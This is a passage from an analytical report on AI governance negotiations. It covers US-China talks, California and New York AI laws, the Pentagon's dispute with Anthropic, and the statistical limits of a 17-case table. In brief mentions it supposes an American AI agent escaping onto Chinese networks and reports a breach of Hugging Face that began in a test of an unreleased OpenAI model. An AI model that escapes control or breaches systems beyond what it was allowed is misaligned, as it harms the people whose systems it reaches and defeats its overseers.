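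The restrictions also began in 2022, before the two countries held any formal talks about AI. They fit the theory of shifting power, but they don't show that fear of a shift has kept the two governments from agreeing on testing. The US government might restrict chips and still sign a testing agreement if it thought each made the country safer.

### Vague terms and few offers

Neither government is publicly known to have proposed limits or inspections and been turned down, so the public record can't be used to test whether private information has held up a deal. Both have secrets, including unreleased models, military uses of AI and perhaps the amount of computing power they can use. An exchange of testing methods would reveal little about any of these.

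Fearon's argument that doubts about enforcement lead to vague agreements fits better, since both the military understanding and the promised guardrails are very vague. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has said how it would monitor compliance. It is hard to imagine how an outsider could monitor it, because a commander who approves hundreds of machine recommendations an hour is formally involved in every decision but may be judging none of them.

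The same negotiators have been more precise about trade. In September they extended their tariff truce to 10 January 2027, and they have a framework for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Importers can see at once if a government breaks its promise on tariffs. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group thinks both sides may start with easier subjects, such as farm goods, to show results and build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, points out that the first accounts of the Shenzhen meeting gave no starting date for the lower tariffs. Weak enforcement is therefore probably not the only reason for vagueness.

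Washington may also not want a binding agreement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the dialogue in September but said it must not "drift toward global governance". Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. If the United States prefers no deal to a binding one, there is no bargaining range, even if each side has judged the other's power correctly.

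However, Trump opposed a slowdown in September partly because he feared that China would take the lead, and a limit that China also observed would carry less of that risk. By November he was telling reporters that both countries wanted "moderate regulations". WGCU notes that he was also under pressure at home over a series of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean that he had changed his view of American strength.

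The incident channel needs less enforcement because a government can gain by using it honestly. Suppose an American AI agent escapes and may reach Chinese computer networks. A prompt warning would benefit China by 50 but harm the United States by 10, because it would reveal a flaw in the model. Washington should send the warning if it thinks doing so will raise its chance of later receiving an equally valuable one by more than 20 percentage points. It might also want to make clear that the escape was not a deliberate attack. Bessent said one purpose of the dialogue was to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems."

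### What each side would have to reveal

Coe and Vaynman's theory of inspection predicts that rivals will avoid agreements whose monitoring exposes valuable secrets. Washington interrupted UK AISI's access to new American models, which suggests that it considers such exposure a serious risk. If it hesitates to let Britain see unreleased models, it is very unlikely to show them to China, which it accuses of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology.

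China might gain more than the United States from mutual access to models. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so American officials can examine them after release without Beijing's consent, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models secret. Washington would therefore gain mainly from seeing unreleased Chinese models, while Beijing would also learn about American models already on sale.

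Exchanging testing practices is attractive because each government can improve its own tests without opening its developers' models to the other. However, a good test for biological weapons contains questions that might help someone build such a weapon, and a good hacking test shows which attacks the testers worry about. The two governments could safely share how to run a test and record its results, but would probably keep the most sensitive questions to themselves.

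The theory would predict all this, but it hasn't had a real test. In the arms control cases, governments first wanted a limit and then argued over what inspectors could see. China and the United States have not publicly reached the point of wanting a limit on AI.

### Approval at home

The United States and China have no text on AI that anyone in either country could reject, so we can't run the clearest test of Putnam's theory. But there are signs of how domestic politics could shrink the set of acceptable deals.

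Trump can reach a political understanding with Xi without Congress, but a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January are likely to press for stricter controls on advanced chips, according to William Yang of the International Crisis Group, quoted in The Straits Times. If Beijing asked for more chips in return for limits on Chinese models, even members of Congress who want strict AI rules might oppose the deal.

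Trump's own officials also disagree. At least until the November rule, Bessent favored tighter chip controls than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the two countries' armed forces have been negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but that disagreements within the American administration have slowed progress. If officials cannot easily agree on rules for ships and aircraft, which the two armed forces have discussed for decades, rules for AI may take longer.

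Outsiders know much less about disagreements in Beijing. Xi doesn't face a competitive election or an independent legislature, but the armed forces, the ministries and Chinese developers may still want different agreements. Outsiders can't tell how much he would have to concede to any of them.

The talks also depend heavily on the two presidents. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has about two years left in office, and an unwritten understanding gives the two presidents' successors very little to follow. An agreement to limit AI development would have to outlast his term to be worth much to either side.

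### Developers who would have to comply

Bessent and He can promise to exchange warnings, but the companies that train the models usually learn about an incident first. California usually gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and the report goes to the state government rather than to federal officials. If a developer took all 15 days, an American official would find it hard to warn Beijing in time.

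Beijing has more direct control over its companies than Washington does. Since 2023 it has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, so it could probably add an agreed test to that process. Washington still relies mostly on voluntary testing and disclaimed mandatory licensing in its June order. It could sign an agreement in good faith and then break it because a developer refused to take part, which Putnam called involuntary defection. Export orders can stop a model from reaching foreigners, but they are a poor way to make a company run a particular test.

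Developers might support an agreement with China more readily than a purely American law. In the earlier example, a developer lost 10 by slowing down alone but only 3 if all its rivals slowed down too. An American law would not bind its Chinese rivals. If they took enough of its customers to raise its loss from 3 to 7, a developer that valued the extra caution at 5 would oppose the law. It would accept the same limits if they also applied in China and it trusted Beijing to enforce them.

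## What the cases show about power and agreement

The table lists 17 negotiations that had reached some outcome by early December 2026. It omits the British AI bill and the bills before Congress, which were still pending. It records perceived power only where there is credible evidence from before the outcome. The last column gives the explanation that seems to fit best, and it is the least reliable because anyone who fills it in already knows how the talks ended.

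| Negotiation | Government without a deal | Other side without a deal | Perceived power, and the evidence | Grade | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Tests public models | Developers release as planned | Neither observable | Talks only | Weak enforcement |
| Seoul, 2024 | Each country legislates alone | Developers keep safety plans private | Neither observable | Voluntary | Low cost of agreeing |
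| First US testing agreements, 2024 | Tests public models | Developers face more pressure for state laws | Neither observable | Voluntary | Low cost, some fear of a law |
| SB 1047, 2024 | California has no law | Developers avoid new duties | Neither observable, public warnings only | Collapse | Approval at home |
| EU code, 2025 | Checks each company's own method | Developers prove compliance another way | Neither observable, OpenAI withdrew its threat to leave | Voluntary | Earlier law |
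| SB 53, 2025 | Risks a second veto | Developers avoid new duties for now | Sponsors weak, fairly credible | Binding | Smaller demand |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | New York has no law | Developers avoid new duties for now | Neither observable, ambiguous campaign spending | Binding, perhaps not a deal with developers | Approval at home |
| Pentagon contract, 2026 | Switches suppliers | Anthropic fights penalties in court | Neither observable, claims made to the other side | Collapse | Dispute over the final say |
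| New US testing agreements, 2026 | Orders reviews | Developers risk such an order | Neither observable | Voluntary | Low cost, some fear of an order |
| Draft executive order, May 2026 | Relies on existing agreements | Developers release as planned | Neither observable | Collapse | Approval at home |
| Export order, June 2026 | Keeps the ban | Anthropic's models stay offline | Anthropic weak, tentative | Voluntary | Costly delay, checkable demand |
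| Limits on GPT-5.6, 2026 | Could block the model | OpenAI risks an export order | Neither observable | Voluntary | Credible threat |
| Review framework, August 2026 | Decides case by case | Developers risk sudden orders | OpenAI weak, tentative | Talks only | Credible threat |
| EU access to Mythos, 2026 | Tests other models | Anthropic loses few European sales | Neither observable, public claims only | Talks only | Washington's restrictions |
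| British access, October 2026 | Britain tests after release | Washington keeps the first look | Neither observable | Talks only | Washington's restrictions |
| White House accord, 2026 | Waits for more incidents or for Congress | Developers face pressure for a law | Neither observable, public statements only | Voluntary | Low cost, some fear of a law |
| US and China, 2026 | Washington keeps its chip controls | Beijing builds its own chips | Neither observable, public boasts only | Talks only | Weak enforcement |

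Two of these negotiations ended in binding law, seven in voluntary agreements, five in only talks or principles, and three in collapse. The EU's negotiation over access to Mythos is counted under talks or principles because nobody published any terms, although the EU's cybersecurity agency eventually got a model to test.

### Does the stronger government get the firmer deal?

The US federal government has more power to hurt a developer than any other government in the table. It was a main party in ten of the 17 negotiations, and none of those ten ended in a binding agreement. Both binding outcomes came from states whose maximum penalties are $1 million to $3 million per violation. If greater power led to firmer agreements, one would expect the federal government to have more binding outcomes than the states.

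One possible reason is that a state can do little to influence a developer except pass a law, while federal officials can also use contracts, export orders and phone calls. The legal form of a deal may therefore depend more on what tools a government has and what its leaders want than on how strong it is.

Three comparisons also count against actual advantage as the explanation. California's legal powers barely changed between the failure of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. Federal officials threatened Anthropic with severe losses in February 2026 and imposed them in June, but talks collapsed in February and succeeded in June. The European Commission had a law to support its request for access to Mythos, but it got access after Britain, which had no such law. The best evidence for actual advantage is that Anthropic and OpenAI both cooperated within weeks of officials showing that they could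 stop a model's sales overnight.

Actual advantage is also harder to measure than the table suggests. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. But MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials told the appeals court in October that the Pentagon was still interested in Mythos. They were supporting Anthropic's request for a rehearing, so they may have exaggerated the harm of losing it as a supplier. Anthropic's position was also weaker than its victory in California suggests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had to win only one of the two cases to put contractors that rely on Claude at legal risk.

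### Does feeling strong or weak matter?

The table has 34 possible entries for perceived power, one for each side in each negotiation. Only three can be filled in, and all three are "weak". SB 53's sponsors got a binding law, Anthropic got a voluntary agreement in June, and OpenAI's talks over the review framework produced no public terms. The same apparent belief preceded three different grades, so it didn't predict the grade in these cases.

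None of the three negotiations collapsed, which fits the idea that parties that feel weak avoid a breakdown. However, no party was coded as "strong," so there is no comparison. The coding rules also make weakness easier to find than strength, because an admission of weakness counts as evidence but an unsupported claim of strength does not.

Accepting public claims at face value would fill in more of the table, but the prediction about perceived advantage would still fail. Hegseth would count as "strong" before a collapse, which fits the prediction. The EU code and the US-China talks would count against it. OpenAI would count as "strong" because of its 2023 remark about leaving the EU, yet it signed the EU's code two years later. Trump boasted of American leadership while agreeing to keep talking to China.

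### Does disagreement about power ruin talks?

Testing Blainey's idea requires credible entries for both sides of the same negotiation, and the table has no such pair. The Pentagon talks come closest. Hegseth said he could replace Claude, and Anthropic was prepared to go to court. Both later ran into difficulties, but that doesn't show that either had been overconfident.

The White House accord is weak evidence against the idea. In September 2026 Bessent told CNBC that AI companies "can slow down anytime they want to", as *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reported. Amodei was calling for a slowdown across the industry, presumably because he thought a company that slowed down alone would lose too much. The two men seem to have disagreed about whether a developer could reasonably slow down without a deal, yet Anthropic and five other companies signed the accord that month.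 The evidence is weak because both remarks were public and carried little risk for the speaker.

Several failures can also be explained without any disagreement about power. SB 1047 failed because Newsom refused to sign it, and the May draft order failed because Trump refused to sign it. Anthropic stopped sharing its newest model with Britain after a request from Washington. Blainey's idea may be right about some talks without explaining these three cases.

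### Do crises produce agreements?

A frightening incident might matter more than how powerful each side thinks it is. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that US-China rivalry, weak institutions and companies' control of information make binding international rules nearly impossible in normal times. A crisis could briefly make doing nothing worse than cooperating.

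They think the result depends on four conditions: leaders present the crisis as a shared threat, somebody has authority that others accept, institutions already exist to carry out decisions, and the main parties' interests are close enough for reforms to last.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once and led to new international rules on bank capital. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It changed how Britain handles cyberattacks but led to little international governance, because no institution had jurisdiction. In the COVID-19 pandemic, governments mostly acted separately. Wilkinson and colleagues chose these cases partly because the responses were so different. Since all three were crises, they can't show whether agreements are less common in quiet periods.

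The closest test in AI is OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful AI systems to slow down or stop. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. Four months later the bill was still in committee.

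The bill might not have covered the breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors had probably drafted most of it before the breach. If so, the breach affected the timing of its introduction more than its contents.

The White House also became more lenient in some ways as alarm grew. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the June order on testing before release as an apparent reaction to cyber risks, but notes that the administration "apparently went in the other direction" in September by endorsing self-policing. The accord did add outside auditors. California and New York had passed their binding laws in 2025 without a comparable incident, which counts against the idea that a binding agreement needs a crisis.

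The European response fits the Chatham House argument better. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers, while the United States had no federal regulator with similar authority.

A crisis may also affect laws slowly, through elections. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice in November's elections. But the question combined the two subjects, so some of those voters may have cared more about electricity than about rogue agents. Crowell & Moring reports that voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers.

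A crisis isn't fully separate from bargaining power either. If a breach convinced a developer that a strict law was as likely as the government thought, it could remove their mutual optimism and make a deal possible. To tell whether a breach had this effect, a study would have to measure both sides' forecasts before and after it.

### Smaller demands, earlier laws and China

When the same parties tried twice, a smaller demand best explains why the second attempt succeeded. SB 53 dropped most of SB 1047's duties, and the order Trump signed in June cut the longest review from 90 days to 30. Other cases don't fit this pattern. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions, but the Pentagon talks collapsed anyway. The EU kept outside testing in its code, and 26 companies still signed. Britain lost access and then regained it, though it seems to have asked for the same access throughout.

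This explanation can easily become circular, since after any deal one can say that the demand must have been small enough. Counting the duties in each draft before the outcome is known would avoid this. A side may also demand less because it thinks its position is weak. SB 53's sponsors apparently asked for less because they feared another veto, so that fear could have affected the outcome by changing the bill.

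The existence of an earlier law explains the EU code fairly well, because signing made it easier to comply with that law. Yet Meta refused to sign under the same law, and developers signed agreements in Seoul and Washington that no law required. If any legal power that can hurt a developer that refuses counts as an earlier law, the explanation also covers the June export order. But Anthropic's refusal in the Pentagon talks, despite two threats to use such powers, then needs explaining.

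Competition with China helps explain why Trump resists binding limits, but it can't explain changes that happened while competition stayed much the same. He called off the May order partly because of China, then signed a very similar one 12 days later. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March that China could not accept outside access to confidential model weights, and that the United States had no incentive to accept international limits. The lack of a binding US-China agreement is consistent with this. But competition didn't prevent all cooperation. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety three days after Washington tightened its chip rules.

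### How little 17 cases can prove

Guessing by coin toss would get at least 8 of 10 episodes right 5.5% of the time, because 56 of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes contain eight or more correct guesses. With seven predictors to test (three ideas about power and four rival explanations), at least one would do this well by chance about a third of the time if they were independent.

Coin-tossing is also too easy to beat. Always guessing "no binding agreement" would have been right in 15 of the 17 cases, or 88%. A predictor that was right in 13 cases would have been less accurate than that, even though coin-tossing would do that well only 2.5% of the time. Broadband Breakfast cites a count by CCIA, the trade group, of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Guessing that every bill would fail would also have been right 88% of the time, though many of those bills had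 nothing to do with testing or disclosure.

The 17 cases aren't independent. Anthropic took part in more than half of them, and the Trump administration was a main party in nine. One negotiation often affected the next. For example, OpenAI could see from the export order against Anthropic what might happen if it refused. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, thought that even the Bletchley summit had spurred other governments to act faster. If the 17 cases contain only as much information as six independent ones, a predictor would have to be right in all six to be distinguishable from chance, because coin-tossing gets at least five right 11% of the time.

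### Talks that nobody hears about

The table probably contains too many successes and too many public quarrels, because other cases are harder to observe. A government may never make a request that it expects a developer to refuse, and a developer may comply before talks begin if it expects the government to win. Some refusals happen in private meetings, and neither side has much reason to announce them.

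Unreported failures can also hide the effect of beliefs. Suppose there were 100 possible negotiations, and outsiders heard about every deal but only one failure in five.

| | Sides agree about their relative power | Sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Deals | 40 | 10 |
| Failures | 10 | 40 |
| Failures that outsiders hear about | 2 | 8 |
| True success rate | 80% | 20% |
| Success rate that outsiders see | 95% | 56% |

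Disagreement actually lowers the success rate by 60 percentage points, but outsiders see a difference of about 40, which they could easily miss in a small sample.

Legislatures work in public, so outsiders know that Utah's HB 286 failed. The table leaves it out because a White House objection probably decided the outcome. According to Keith, its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring the proposal back in the coming session. Some failures are temporary, so researchers also need to decide in advance how long to wait for an outcome.

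### Coding negotiations before they end

A better test would follow live negotiations. So that they couldn't drop the cases that didn't fit, researchers would publish their selection rules beforehand, such as including every state bill that requires frontier developers to report incidents, along with a date for grading each outcome.

Some outcomes already have deadlines. The White House accord sets dates for hiring auditors and adopting internal standards, and the Kill Switch Act must pass before the current Congress ends in early January or start again.

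One group of coders would record what each side would get without a deal, and another would record what each side appeared to believe. Neither group would see the other's entries, and at least two people would code each negotiation separately. Two coders who each marked 80% of entries "not observable" at random would agree on whether an entry was observable 68% of the time, so the coders' actual agreement would have to be well above 68% to suggest that the coding was reliable.

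Each theory would then have to give a probability of a binding agreement before the outcome is known. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting a binding agreement as 1 and anything else as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose a theory gives a bill a 60% chance of becoming a binding agreement, while a forecaster who knows only the past record gives it 12%. If the bill succeeds, the theory scores 0.16 and the forecaster 0.77. If it fails, the theory scores 0.36 and the forecaster 0.01. A theory of bargaining power would be useful if its average score over many negotiations were lower than the forecaster's.

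Showing that a predictor does better than guessing would take a fair number of cases. With ten independent cases, it would need nine correct answers for the probability of doing that well by guessing to fall below 5%. A predictor that is right 80% of the time would reach nine in only 38% of such studies. With 30 cases, it would need 20 correct answers and would reach that in 97% of studies. Ten of the 17 negotiations in the table reached their outcomes in 2026, so collecting 30 might take three years at that pace, and longer if many of them depended on one another.

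Studying state legislatures could speed this up because they often consider similar bills at the same time. Elections could also help researchers separate the effect of bargaining power from other causes. Democrats took full control of six more states in November, according to Lau and colleagues. Researchers could compare talks in states where control narrowly changed with talks in states where it nearly changed, since the developers and their models would be the same in both.

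The hardest part would still be learning what negotiators believe. Researchers could ask each side for a confidential forecast of what will happen without a deal, and keep it sealed until the talks end. Negotiators would have less reason to bluff if the other side couldn't see their answers. Developers might still refuse because a court could order the researchers to hand over the forecasts, and legislators might worry about leaks. A pilot study could begin with trade groups and legislative staff, who may have less to lose than chief executives and governors.
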